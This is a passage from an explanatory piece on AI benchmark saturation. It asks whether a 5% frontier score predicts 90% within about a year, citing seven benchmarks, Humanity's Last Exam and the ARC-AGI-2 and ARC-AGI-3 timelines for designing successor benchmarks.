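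On only three of the seven benchmarks in the comparison of crossing times, the frontier score reached 90% within 14 months of first passing 5%. Predicting saturation within about a year from a score of 5% would therefore have been wrong more often than right. The prediction is more useful when limited to cases where the method behind the score is still improving, which excludes the program search of 2020. Even then, it fails for Humanity's Last Exam, which reasoning models have still not saturated.

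The warning may also come too late to replace a benchmark in time. An early version of ARC-AGI-3 came out in the summer of 2025 and the full benchmark in March 2026, at least six months later. Designers who start on a successor when the frontier score reaches 5% would probably have had enough time with ARC-AGI-2, but not with ARC-AGI-3. To get more notice, they would have to measure partial progress, such as how often a model identifies a game's mechanics. According to Alberto, Sol almost always identified the mechanics in July, but went wrong when it had to turn them into a plan.
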